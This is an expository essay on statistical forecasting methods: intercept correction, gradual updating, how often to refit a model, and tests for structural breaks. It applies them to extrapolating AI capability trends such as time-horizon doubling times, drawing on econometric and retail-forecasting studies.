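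### Level shifts and intercept correction

The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements developed a theory of forecasting for economies that change abruptly. In *Economic Forecasting* (2001), they list nine sources of forecast error, including omitted variables, imprecise coefficients and mismeasured data, and conclude that shifts in intercepts and linear trends do the most damage. A straight trend line for AI capability consists only of an intercept and a linear trend, so such shifts can affect every part of it.

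Level shifts are so harmful because they push every later forecast error in the same direction. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares two kinds of change in an economic model. If the long-run average of the series shifts, forecasts remain biased until the forecaster updates the estimate of that average. If the average stays the same and all the other coefficients change, the errors get larger but still average zero.

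One remedy is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecasts. For a trend line, this is the same as re-anchoring.

The correction can make the forecast worse. Suppose the forecaster knows the true line, apart from a lasting jump of size s just before the latest score. Without a correction, the expected squared error is σ² + s². Adding the latest error to the forecast removes the bias but adds that score's noise, so the expected squared error becomes 2σ². The correction therefore helps only if the jump is larger than σ. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, derive a similar result for economic models in which each value depends on earlier ones. In those models, a constant correction doubles the error variance one step ahead and more than doubles it further out.

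Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise. Averaging four errors that all came after the jump lowers the expected squared error to 1.25σ². If only the latest error came after the jump, the average captures a quarter of the jump, and the expected squared error is 1.25σ² + 0.56s². In that case, using the latest error alone works better if the jump exceeds about 1.2σ.

Clements and Hendry tested these corrections on British wages, prices and unemployment. Their main model assumed a stable long-run relationship between the three. They estimated it once, on data up to the end of 1979, and forecast up to twelve quarters ahead from each quarter until 1992. The relationship seems to have changed during the 1980s, after a recession and a shift in economic policy, but the model kept pulling its forecasts back towards the old relationship. Clements and Hendry compared it with a simpler model,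 also estimated once, that forecast only changes from the latest levels.

These are the RMSEs for wages in per cent, calculated from the means and standard deviations of the errors that they report:

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run model, uncorrected | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Corrected by the latest error | 1.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
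| Corrected by the average of four errors | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Model of changes only | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

Correcting by the latest error improved forecasts one and four quarters ahead but worsened those eight and twelve quarters ahead. At twelve quarters, it cut the average error from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7% to 12.2%. Correcting by the average of four errors improved the wage forecasts at every horizon in the table, but both corrections made the price forecasts worse at twelve quarters.

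The model of changes did well with coefficients up to thirteen years old because every forecast started from the latest levels. That supports re-anchoring with an old slope. The long-run model, however, is evidence for re-estimation. In an earlier study, Grayham Mizon found that a similar model gave satisfactory one-quarter forecasts when he estimated the long-run relationship on data up to 1993 and the remaining coefficients on data up to 1979. Newer data would have corrected the part of the model that had gone wrong, although forecasters in 1979 did not have those data.

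The best response can also depend on the forecast horizon. Hendry and Clements describe a comparison at Norway's central bank in which simple extrapolations that fitted the past badly still beat the bank's economic model up to four quarters ahead. At twelve quarters the bank's model was more accurate because the extrapolations, though less biased, had much more variance.

Castle and colleagues compare such corrections to insurance. The corrections increase the error variance in ordinary times, but avoid a run of errors in the same direction after a break. How much they help overall depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are. Castle and colleagues also warn that an error in the latest observation affects a forecast in the same way as a level shift, so later data revisions may reduce the benefit of correcting.

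Swamy, Conway and LeBlanc (1988) raised a more basic objection in *The Stochastic Coefficients Approach to Econometric Modeling, Part II*. They argued that a forecaster who adjusts the constant term but keeps the other original estimates may violate the laws of probability, because the forecast no longer comes from a consistent model. The British results suggest that such adjustments can still work, but the objection does support starting with a model that allows coefficients to change.

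### Gradual updating

A forecaster can also move the level and slope part of the way towards each new score. A simple version has four steps:

1. Expected score = old level + old slope × time since the last score
2. Surprise = new score − expected score
3. New level = expected score + k × surprise
4. New slope = old slope + g × surprise

If k and g are both zero, the forecaster ignores the new score. If k is 1 and g is zero, the forecaster re-anchors. Other values give a partial adjustment.

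In the invented series of models A to F, model F was one doubling above the old line. With k = 0.5 and g = 0.02 doublings per month, the level at month 31 rises by half a doubling and the doubling time falls from 6.0 to 5.4 months. The forecast for month 43 is then about 14 hours, compared with 8.5 hours without an update and 17 hours with re-anchoring.

The Kalman filter is a standard method for calculating k and g. The forecaster specifies how noisy the scores are and how much the true level and slope tend to move between them. The filter gives a new score more weight if the forecaster is unsure where the trend now stands, and less if the score is imprecise. For example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. If the forecaster's estimate for that date, before seeing the score, was equally uncertain, the filter would move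 the level about halfway to the new score.

The simplest case has a level that drifts at random and no slope. If q is the variance of the lasting changes between scores divided by the variance of the measurement noise, k settles at

k = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

The value of k is 0.27 for q = 0.1, 0.62 for q = 1 and 0.92 for q = 10. A low k protects the forecast from noise but makes it slow to follow a real change. After a lasting jump and three new scores, a forecaster with k = 0.27 still has 39% of the gap to close, while one with k = 0.62 has about 6%.

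In this simple case the filter is equivalent to an exponentially weighted average, in which each score's weight shrinks by a constant factor as newer ones arrive. Castle and colleagues note that such averages do well in forecasting competitions and cope relatively well with level shifts. But when Meese and Rogoff tried a related method on exchange rates, with weights that shrank by 5% a month, it didn't beat the random walk. They regarded this as an isolated attempt and suggested that the Kalman filter might be worth trying.

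Forecasters can also give old data some weight after a known break. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) weighted observations differently depending on which period between breaks they came from, and this reduced the mean squared prediction error in simulations. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, consider the harder case in which change is still under way and the forecaster doesn't know its form. They treat rolling windows as one of several ways to reduce the weight of older data. In a rolling window, a score keeps its full weight until it leaves the window, then loses all of it.

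The econometrician Jan Kmenta criticized models with varying coefficients because he thought their users had given up looking for the real causes of the variation. Swamy and colleagues replied that these models make the variation explicit, and that assuming constant coefficients is just as arbitrary. Kmenta's criticism matters for AI trends because a filter can raise its estimate of the pace of progress without any information about why the pace increased. If the cause was temporary, the estimate will come back down only after later scores have come in low.

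Bayesian updating applies the same principle to the slope. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a best estimate of the slope together with a measure of its uncertainty, and combines it with the slope in the new data. The more precise of the two gets more weight. In the twelve-point example, the first six scores can supply the prior and the last six the new evidence. Each half gives a slope with a variance of σ²/17.5. If the forecaster also expects the true slope to change between the halves, with a standard deviation of ω, the weight on the newer slope is

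w = (σ²/17.5 + ω²) / (2σ²/17.5 + ω²)

A forecaster who is certain that the slope is constant sets ω to zero and gives each half a weight of 50%. The weight on the newer slope rises to 63% if ω is 0.2σ and to 84% if ω is 0.5σ. Suppose again that σ is half a doubling and the scores are three months apart. If the first half suggests a doubling time of six months and the second half suggests four months, the combined estimate is 4.8 months when ω is zero and 4.2 months when ω is 0.5σ.

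The twelve scores are weak evidence about which ω is right. Even if the true slope were constant, the difference between the slopes fitted to the two halves would have a standard deviation of 0.34σ from noise alone. Shortening the doubling time from six months to four would change the slope by 0.5σ, only about one and a half times that standard deviation. The forecaster therefore has to choose ω largely from other evidence, such as how often the pace has changed in longer series.

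## Experiments that vary how often a model is refitted

The formulas for a straight line can't settle how often to refit, because that depends on the size and timing of the next change in trend. A few researchers have measured the effect of refitting directly by running one model through the same historical data on several update schedules and comparing the errors. Their data come mostly from macroeconomics and retail.

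### Five schedules for one economic model

Many central banks forecast with a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, a system of equations describing how households, firms and the central bank respond to one another. They usually re-estimate it only occasionally. In *How frequently should we re-estimate DSGE models?*, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014) examined how this affects forecast accuracy.

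Kolasa and Rubaszek tested five schedules for re-estimating a standard model of the US economy: every quarter, every half-year, every year, every two years, and never after the first fit. They estimated the model on seven quarterly series that start in 1966 and used it to forecast output, the price level and the interest rate up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover 1990 to 2011, with 77 to 88 at each horizon. At every forecast origin, the model used only figures published by then. Each refit used an expanding window, and rolling windows led to broadly the same conclusions.

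The table gives the change in RMSE compared with quarterly refitting:

| Refitting | Output, 1 quarter ahead | Output, 3 years | Prices, 1 quarter | Prices, 3 years | Interest rate, 1 quarter | Interest rate, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every half-year | 0% | +1% | 0% | +1% | 0% | 0% |
| Every year | +1% | +1% | 0% | +2% | 0% | −1% |
| Every two years | +3% | +4% | 0% | +7% | +2% | −2% |
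| Never | +1% | +55% | +1% | +81% | +27% | +16% |

Refitting every half-year or every year barely increased errors, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. With a two-year interval, errors were significantly larger in 6 of the 18 combinations of variable and horizon, though never by more than 7%. Never refitting was far worse, raising interest-rate errors by up to 30%, with the largest increase one year ahead. For output and prices, it made little difference one quarter ahead, but the effect grew steadily at longer horizons.

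The never-refitted model still started each forecast from the latest figures, so the nearest equivalent for an AI trend is re-anchoring it to the latest data while keeping the old slope. The model probably did badly at long horizons because a DSGE model's forecasts return towards long-run averages and growth rates, which here were estimated from data ending in 1989.

Density forecasts were more sensitive to the refitting schedule. Kolasa and Rubaszek scored the joint forecast of all three variables by its average log score. Compared with quarterly refitting, yearly refitting lowered the score by up to 0.026, and the loss was significant at five of the six horizons. Refitting every two years lowered it by up to 0.073, and never refitting lowered it by 0.39 to 0.80. A gap of 0.026 means the model typically assigned 2.6% less probability density to the actual outcome, while a gap of 0.80 means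 it assigned less than half as much.

The best interval also depended on how tight the model's priors were and whether it included a financial sector. The main version had fairly tight priors, which limit how far new data can move the coefficients. With looser priors, refitting every two years did not significantly reduce the accuracy of point forecasts for output and prices. In a version with a financial sector, yearly refits raised errors for output and prices by up to 5%. Kolasa and Rubaszek suggest refitting that version twice a year for point forecasts of these two variables.

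### New data and revised data

Someone who refits a model after a year's gap gets different coefficients for two reasons. The sample is four quarters longer, and statisticians have meanwhile corrected some of the earlier quarters. Kolasa and Rubaszek separate the two by imagining an intermediate fit, on the corrected data but without the four new quarters:

new coefficients − old coefficients = (new fit − intermediate fit) + (intermediate fit − old fit)

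The first bracket is the effect of new observations and the second is the effect of revisions. To see which mattered for accuracy, they repeated the test with the final, corrected figures at every forecast origin. That version has no revisions, so any accuracy lost by refitting less often must come from the missing observations.

The yearly and two-yearly schedules each reduced forecast accuracy by about the same amount in both versions. Kolasa and Rubaszek conclude that new observations are the main reason to refit.

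The results for the model that was never refitted are less clear-cut. With the figures available at the time, its errors in three-year output forecasts were 55% larger than with quarterly refitting. With corrected figures they were 8% smaller, but not significantly. Data revisions therefore account for the entire loss of accuracy on output over the 22 years. For prices and interest rates, the never-refitted model's three-year errors were 48% and 35% larger even with corrected figures.

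The output result probably arose because the frozen coefficients came from output figures as published around 1990, while later forecasts started from revised figures. An AI forecaster would create the same mismatch by estimating a slope on METR's first task suite and then extrapolating from a score on a newer one. The output result on corrected data is also a mild example of what Swamy and Schinasi described, since two decades of extra observations did not improve the long-range forecast.

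### Updating some parts of a model and not others

A forecaster can update different parts of a model on different schedules. Exponential smoothing, a popular family of methods, uses the gradual updating described earlier, often with a seasonal pattern as well as a level and a slope. The fractions k and g are its smoothing parameters. The method also requires initial states (the level and slope at the start of the data) and a choice of form, such as whether to include a slope.

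In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) tested updating these parts separately. They used monthly series on many subjects from the M4 forecasting competition and daily sales series from its successor, M5. According to Katz's description of the design, they made three-month forecasts of the monthly data from 36 successive origins and chose the model's form again every 1 to 12 months. In between, they either changed nothing or re-estimated the smoothing parameters, the initial states, or both.

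The intermediate options were about as accurate as a complete update at every origin, sometimes more so, and needed much less computing time. Choosing a new form less often could also make the forecasts more stable. Spiliotis and Petropoulos reached similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

Their results support separating re-estimation from re-specification. For example, an AI forecaster could refit a straight line regularly without reconsidering after every release whether the line should bend. The results are weaker evidence for not updating a model at all, because exponential smoothing updates its level with each observation even when all its parameters are fixed.

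### One model for thousands of series

Large retailers increasingly use global models, which share one set of parameters across all their products. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested how often such models need retraining. Zanotti trained ten models, from pooled linear regression to neural networks, on daily Walmart sales from M5 (28,298 series) and weekly online sales from VN1, a 2024 competition (15,053 series). Over a test year, he retrained them at intervals from one week to the whole year, always on an expanding window.

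Retraining less often barely reduced the accuracy of point forecasts. For most models, errors rose by less than 5% even with no retraining during the year. On the weekly data, periodic retraining was significantly more accurate than retraining every week. Density forecasts needed more frequent updates, as they did for the US economy. On the daily data, their accuracy fell by up to 5 or 6% as the interval between retrainings grew. On the weekly data, their accuracy improved at first, then began to decline at intervals of around four weeks.

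Zanotti also worked out which interval suited each series best:

| Data | Best interval, point forecasts | Best interval, density forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M5, daily sales | 3 to 4 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| VN1, weekly sales | 8 to 10 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He identified these intervals from errors in the test year, so they are the ones that would have worked best in hindsight. A retailer who had to choose each product's interval in advance would gain less.

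Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%. For a retailer of roughly Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that daily-data forecasts cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. He attributes the steady accuracy to stable demand, since neither data set had strong trends or lasting shifts in its patterns. The study therefore shows that old parameters can stay accurate when little changes, but not how long they would stay accurate on a series that grows exponentially.

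### Stability as a goal

Central banks have reasons unrelated to accuracy for refitting rarely. Kolasa and Rubaszek point out that if the coefficients change between two forecasts, the staff must explain how much of the revision comes from new data and how much from the new coefficients. Policymakers also get used to how a model behaves and dislike seeing it change every quarter.

Researchers usually measure stability by comparing successive forecasts for the same date. A common measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage change, which divides the change by the average of the old and new forecasts. In the invented series of models A to F, the forecast for month 43 was 8.5 hours before F came out. Refitting on all six models raised it to 15 hours, a change of 55% on this measure. Adding a bend raised it from 8.5 to 68 hours, a change of 156%. A model that is never refitted always scores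 zero, the best possible score, so stability is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, constructed an example in which more stable forecasts raise profits. A seller orders perishable stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, at a rising cost. Two forecasters are equally accurate at every stage, and the bias in their forecasts halves with each update. The stable forecaster stays on the same side of the true value, while the other jumps from one side to the other. When the seller placed the profit-maximizing order at each stage, it earned 0.8% more with the stable forecaster if margins were high and 2.1% more if they were low. If the seller waited until the last period to order, profits were the same with both forecasters, but lower than when it ordered early with either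 one.

Stability therefore matters to people who have to act early and would find it hard to change course, such as a government that plans years ahead around a forecast of AI capability. Readers who only want the best current estimate don't need it. It is a mistake, though, to make forecasts stable by deliberately moving only part of the way to a better estimate. Each upward revision then tends to be followed by another, so attentive readers can predict the next forecast better than the forecaster admits.

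In a second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured stability on M5, VN1 and the daily series of M4. Retraining global models less often usually made point forecasts more stable, with little loss of accuracy. The stability of density forecasts changed little on daily data and varied by model on weekly data. To balance accuracy and stability, he suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days on daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks on weekly data.

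For comparison, he also tested two classical methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, fitting each series separately. As refits became rarer, the accuracy of these models steadily fell and their stability steadily rose. This seems to conflict with Spiliotis and Petropoulos, who also fitted a separate model to each series and found little harm in rarer updates. But Zanotti's models got either a complete update or none, while Spiliotis and Petropoulos did well with partial updates.

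Global models may still forecast well with old parameters because they have already been trained on thousands of series, so each refit adds little. Part of the gain in stability is probably also specific to machine learning. Training a neural network, unlike fitting by least squares, involves random choices, so retraining can change its forecasts even if the new data contain no surprises.

### Schedules and triggers

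The studies so far use fixed schedules, but a forecaster could instead wait for a sign that the model needs attention. Katz derives a rule for re-specification from its costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the forecaster should look for a new form if

q · K · c_B > c_R

where q is the probability that the current form is wrong in a way that matters, c_B the loss per period that a new form would avoid, K the number of periods over which that loss would accumulate, and c_R the cost of the change. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a straight trend line has become seriously wrong, and that replacing it would then save planners 10 units a quarter for four quarters. The expected saving is 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12 units, so the change is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The cost includes analysts' time and the disruption from a revised forecast as well as computing.

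A fixed schedule is a special case of this rule. Katz measures the evidence against the current form as

D = −log(probability that the current form is right)

If every wrong form is costly, the rule is to act once D exceeds −log(1 − c_R/(K · c_B)). When the change costs half of what it could save, that threshold is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance that the current form is right. Suppose D is 0.10 after each search for a new form and then rises by 0.10 a month. It always crosses the threshold six months after the last search, so a six-month schedule leads to action at the same times as the rule. A trigger can improve on the schedule only if evidence builds up faster at some times, or in some series, than in others.

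Katz tested both approaches on all 47,982 usable monthly series from M4. He fitted exponential smoothing to the latest 36 months and forecast from 36 successive origins. He re-estimated the coefficients every month under every policy, so the policies differed only in when he reselected the model's form.

One kind of trigger was a tracking signal, a method from the 1960s that monitors a model's own forecast errors. The version that R. G. Brown proposed uses the cumulative error, while D. W. Trigg's divides one running average by another:

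signal = smoothed error / smoothed absolute error

Each running average gives the latest error a weight of 20%. If the model always forecasts too low, the errors all have the same sign and the signal is 1. If equal errors alternate in sign, it settles at about 0.1. When the signal goes beyond a limit such as 0.6 in either direction, the forecaster chooses the model's form again.

The other kind was an evidence trigger. Every six months, Katz refitted the current form and all its rivals on the first 24 months of the window and tested them on the last 12. Katz switched to the best rival if it beat the current form by a wide enough margin. Under both kinds of trigger, the forecaster also chose a form again if eight months passed without a change of form or a new search.

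These are the results for forecasts three months ahead, with instability measured by the symmetric percentage change:

| When the forecaster chooses a new form | Error compared with every month | Searches per series | Instability compared with every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | – | 36 | – |
| Every 4 months | 0.00% | 9 | −5.3% |
| Every 8 months | +0.06% | 5 | −5.9% |
| Every 12 months | +0.22% | 3 | −6.2% |
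| Only at the start | +0.87% | 1 | −7.9% |
| Trigg's tracking signal, limit 0.6 | −0.02% | 9 | −4.8% |
| Evidence trigger | +0.22% | 5 | −6.3% |

The policies differed very little. Keeping the original form throughout raised errors by less than 1%, and searching at fixed intervals of two to twelve months was in every case equivalent to searching monthly, within a margin of half a percent that Katz had set in advance.

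The tracking signal had no significant advantage over a four-month schedule at any horizon from 3 to 18 months, although it looks slightly better than any schedule. Both led to about nine searches per series. Katz attributes the lack of benefit from the signal's timing to how it restarts after each search. Its first value is always 1 or −1, and three errors in the same direction are then enough to trigger it. He no longer recommends it as the default way to detect exceptions.

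The evidence trigger did better at longer horizons. It was slightly less accurate than the matching eight-month schedule at three months, probably because it reacted to noise in the 12 test months, but beat that schedule by 0.4% at 18 months. Katz also tried a more cautious version. When the trigger fired, he chose the new form with a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients, instead of adopting the winner of the 12-month test. This version beat the eight-month schedule at all five horizons with almost the same number of searches, though by less than 0.2% at three months.

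In a simulation with the model's form held fixed, evidence from the fit to past data had almost no correlation with later forecast losses (0.03). The gap in out-of-sample accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.34. This supports monitoring forecast errors rather than refitting several curves to see which passes closest to the points.

Other simulations show why no single policy suits every series. After an abrupt, lasting shift, updating everything at once worked best, even compared with a trigger that fired quickly. Policies that rarely changed anything did best after outliers or a temporary burst.

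Katz re-estimated the coefficients every month, so his experiment doesn't show when to re-estimate them. *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining* (Katz, 2026) applies a similar cost rule to that decision. The forecaster keeps a second copy of the model that learns from every observation, measures how far it has moved from the copy in use, and compares the expected loss from keeping the copy in use with the cost of a refit. This is easy for a trend line. The forecaster could privately track the gap between the old and refitted doubling times and publish a revision only when the gap mattered to users.

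*When to retrain a machine learning model* addresses the same decision when there are few observations. Its method predicts how the model's performance will change, accounting for uncertainty, and weighs the likely decline against the cost of retraining. It consistently outperformed earlier approaches on seven data sets. All seven were classification problems, in which a model assigns items to categories, so the result is only weak evidence about extrapolating a trend.

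### What carries over to a single short series

In all of these experiments, even the models with old parameters used recent observations, so none of the experiments tested the equivalent of leaving an AI trend line unchanged as new scores arrive. Their evidence that old coefficients can remain useful for a while therefore supports, at most, re-anchoring the line.

The refitting intervals don't carry over to AI series either. Kolasa and Rubaszek had 96 quarters of data when they began their forecasts, so a year added about 4% to the sample and two years about 8%. METR's larger suite started with 11 frontier models, so one more model adds 9%. When a least-squares line is fitted to 96 equally spaced points, an error in the last score shifts the forecast four steps ahead by about 4% of the error, compared with 45% when there are twelve points. Yearly refitting was harmless in the US data partly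 because a year of new observations could hardly change the coefficients. In an AI series, a year may bring enough frontier models to change the slope substantially, so skipping a refit loses more information, but each refit also lets in more noise.

An average over thousands of series is also a weak guide to any one of them. On three-month forecasts, Katz's evidence trigger and the eight-month schedule had different average errors in 12,459 series, and the schedule was better in 54.8% of these. With so many series, that majority is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it gives little reason to prefer the schedule for any single series. Retailers can follow the average because they forecast thousands of products, but an AI forecaster has one or two series and needs to avoid large errors in those.

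Zanotti's retail comparison models are closer to the AI case than his global ones because he fitted them to one series at a time. They lost accuracy steadily as refits became rarer. The difference between point and density forecasts also seems likely to hold for AI, since it appeared in forecasts of both the US economy and retail sales. People forecasting AI progress have an additional reason to keep updating their uncertainty, because with 11 points around a straight line, the estimated size of the noise is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

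Triggers are harder to use on so few points. Katz's evidence trigger needs 36 observations, three times as many as most AI trends have. A tracking signal could start after three forecasts, but it would give many false alarms. Even if the trend is unchanged and errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the next three points will all fall on the same side of the line one time in four. This will happen more often if the line's slope is slightly wrong.

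Saving computation motivates much of the retail research, but it doesn't matter here because a spreadsheet can refit a trend line instantly. The remaining drawback of refitting is that it disrupts anyone who relies on the forecast. But the US results suggest that keeping coefficients frozen can greatly increase forecast errors at the long horizons that matter most for AI.

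## Detecting a break in a trend and choosing which data to keep

The best response to a surprising score depends on whether the trend itself has changed. Economists call a lasting change in a trend's level or slope a structural break, and they test for one by estimating how often chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in the data. A forecaster who finds a break must decide how much of the older data to keep.

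### Testing past data

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. It assumes that the forecaster chose the date of the possible break without looking at the scores, for instance because a new training method appeared then. The forecaster fits the trend with and without a break at that date and compares the squared residuals, which are the squared gaps between the scores and the line:

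Chow statistic = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − p)]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals without the break and S₂ the sum with it. The model with the break has p coefficients, q more than the model without it, and n is the number of scores.

For the invented series of models A to F, with a bend at month 25, S₁ is 0.639 and S₂ is 0.167. The statistic is 8.5, but with so few scores it must exceed 10.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The test therefore can't rule out a straight line, even though model F is one doubling above the old line and the bend halves the doubling time.

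The forecaster picked month 25 after seeing F, so even that result overstates the evidence for the bend. Richard Quandt suggested testing for a break at an unknown date by calculating the Chow statistic for every possible date and taking the largest. The largest of many statistics tends to be high even if the trend never changed, so Chow's threshold no longer applies. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993.

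*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) gives the 5% thresholds for detecting a change in one coefficient of a long series. The test statistic is the estimated change divided by its standard error, squared. The threshold is 3.84 if the forecaster knows the date of the possible break and 8.85 if the forecaster searches for it, so a forecaster who searches needs a change of about 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0. A forecaster who searched but used the lower threshold would find a break in roughly one in three series that have none. These thresholds apply to coefficients such as an average level. The slope of a trend line needs different thresholds, but searching raises those too.

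The search for a break usually skips the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to only two or three points is too imprecise to compare. In a series of twelve frontier models, the search therefore can't find a break at the last one or two, where AI forecasters most want to detect one.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would. Each segment must contain a minimum number of scores. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) used the method in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* and required ten observations between breaks. If every segment must be that long, the method needs 20 scores to find even one break, and METR's larger suite started with 11 frontier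 models.

Forecasters can also skip the significance test. In segmented regression, they fit lines with no bend, one bend, two bends and so on, and choose between them with an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients. The Schwarz criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + p · ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p counts the coefficients, including the dates of any bends. The lowest value wins. For models A to F, the straight line scores about −10 and the bent line about −14, so the criterion prefers the bend that Chow's test couldn't establish. With six scores, an extra coefficient costs only ln(6), or 1.8. If the true trend were straight, noise alone would make the BIC prefer a bend at month 25 more than one time in five, and more often still if the forecaster tried other dates. A bend that wins on the BIC in a short AI series is therefore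 weak evidence of a break.

### How long a faster trend takes to show

Suppose that the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four. The slope rises from 1.71 to 3 doublings a year, a change of 1.29. Suppose too that each score has noise of half a doubling, and that the forecaster knows the old slope and the date of the change. The standard error of the new slope is

standard error = σ / √(sum of squared gaps between release dates and their average)

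For models at equal intervals, this gives:

| Frontier models since the change | Standard error of the new slope | Change in slope, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 over half a year | 1.20 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 6 over a year | 0.60 | 2.2 | 58% |
| 12 over a year | 0.46 | 2.8 | 80% |

After half a year, a forecaster would miss this large acceleration four times out of five. Waiting longer improves the estimate more than adding models does. Spreading the same six models over a full year halves the standard error, while doubling their number within that year reduces it by less than a quarter.

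Not knowing the date of the break matters much more than uncertainty about the old slope. Slope uncertainty as large as the confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues reported for their original trend raises the standard error with twelve models only from 0.46 to 0.49. With the date unknown and a threshold of 3.0 standard errors, the chance of detecting the break after a year and twelve models falls from 80% to a little over 40%.

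The forecaster can detect the change sooner by assuming that the new trend starts on the old line. If the forecaster knows that line precisely, the change is 1.9 standard errors after six models in half a year and 5.3 after twelve in a year. But this assumption makes it easy to mistake a one-off jump for faster growth. If a new technique raised all six scores by one doubling without changing the slope, the forecaster would estimate that progress had sped up by 2.7 doublings a year.

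### Watching for a break as scores arrive

A forecaster who tracks AI progress will want to check for a break after every release. The tests above are unsuitable for this because their thresholds limit false alarms in a single test on a fixed set of data, and each repetition adds another chance of one (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996, *Monitoring Structural Change*). *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, makes the same point about central banks monitoring the economy for changes. Suppose a forecaster checks after each new model, at the 5% level, whether the average error of the old line differs from zero. If the line is right, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% within ten models and 25% within twenty. Chu and colleagues point out that a false alarm is certain if the checks never stop.

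They proposed two monitoring procedures that limit the total risk. One compares the refitted coefficients with those from the historical data. The other builds on the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which James Durbin and two colleagues introduced in 1975. The forecaster divides each forecast error by the usual size of the noise and adds it to a running total. While the trend holds, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a break, most errors have the same sign and the total drifts away from zero.

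The forecaster raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, which has to widen as scores accumulate. For a line that the forecaster knows exactly, one suitable limit after n new scores is

limit = √[(n + m) · (6.0 + ln(1 + n/m))]

where m is a constant that the forecaster sets in advance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the total ever crosses this limit is below 5%, however long the monitoring goes on.

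With m = 6, the limit is 9.0 after six scores and 11.3 after twelve. In the example of the faster doubling time, with twelve models a year, the average running total would be 3.5 after six scores and 15.4 after twelve. It would cross the limit at about the tenth or eleventh model, ten or eleven months after the change. A single test after twelve scores would require a total of only 6.8, compared with 11.3 under continuous monitoring.

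Chu and colleagues found in simulations that detection speed depended on the size and date of the break and the amount of noise. Their method controls false alarms when the historical sample is long. With a short history, the line fitted to it may be slightly too flat, and then its errors drift upwards even without a break.

### Detecting an acceleration in capability scores

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method of combining benchmarks could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated noisy benchmark scores for AI models whose capabilities grew faster from a chosen date. Their example settings had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after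 the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all new models followed the faster trend. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. A larger acceleration sped up detection surprisingly little.

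The simulated data were much more informative than a series of time horizons. In the example settings, a year at double the pace raised capability above the old trend by about seven times the typical noise. In the earlier example, where the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a year at the faster pace raises it by only 2.6 times the noise. The simulation also had about 60 releases a year from which to find the frontier.

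False alarms were common too. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the procedure still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. This is probably because it uses only the ratio of the two slopes, without accounting for how imprecise they are. A few scores that happen to be high after the bend can easily double the slope there.

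An alarm from this procedure should therefore only modestly raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an acceleration. If the forecaster puts that chance at 20% and the procedure would detect 90% of real accelerations, an alarm raises it to 37%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, and suggest sequential tests might do better. On the real scores, the slope after the estimated break was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the factor of two they required.

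### Why a real break may not matter for forecasts

Many economic series contain breaks, but allowing for them often does little to improve forecasts. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) reports that James Stock and Mark Watson found this in 1996 for a wide range of US series. The reason is the same trade-off between bias and noise as before, so dropping the older scores helps only if the break is large enough.

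The condition is simplest for a series that varies around a constant average. Suppose that the average shifts by Δ, with n₁ scores before the shift and n₂ after it. Dropping the older scores lowers the expected squared error only if

Δ² > σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂

The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated shift, so the shift has to be larger than one standard error of its estimate. In the twelve-point trend from the earlier section, the change had to be somewhat larger, about 1.4 standard errors of the difference in slopes, before using only the last six points worked better than using all twelve.

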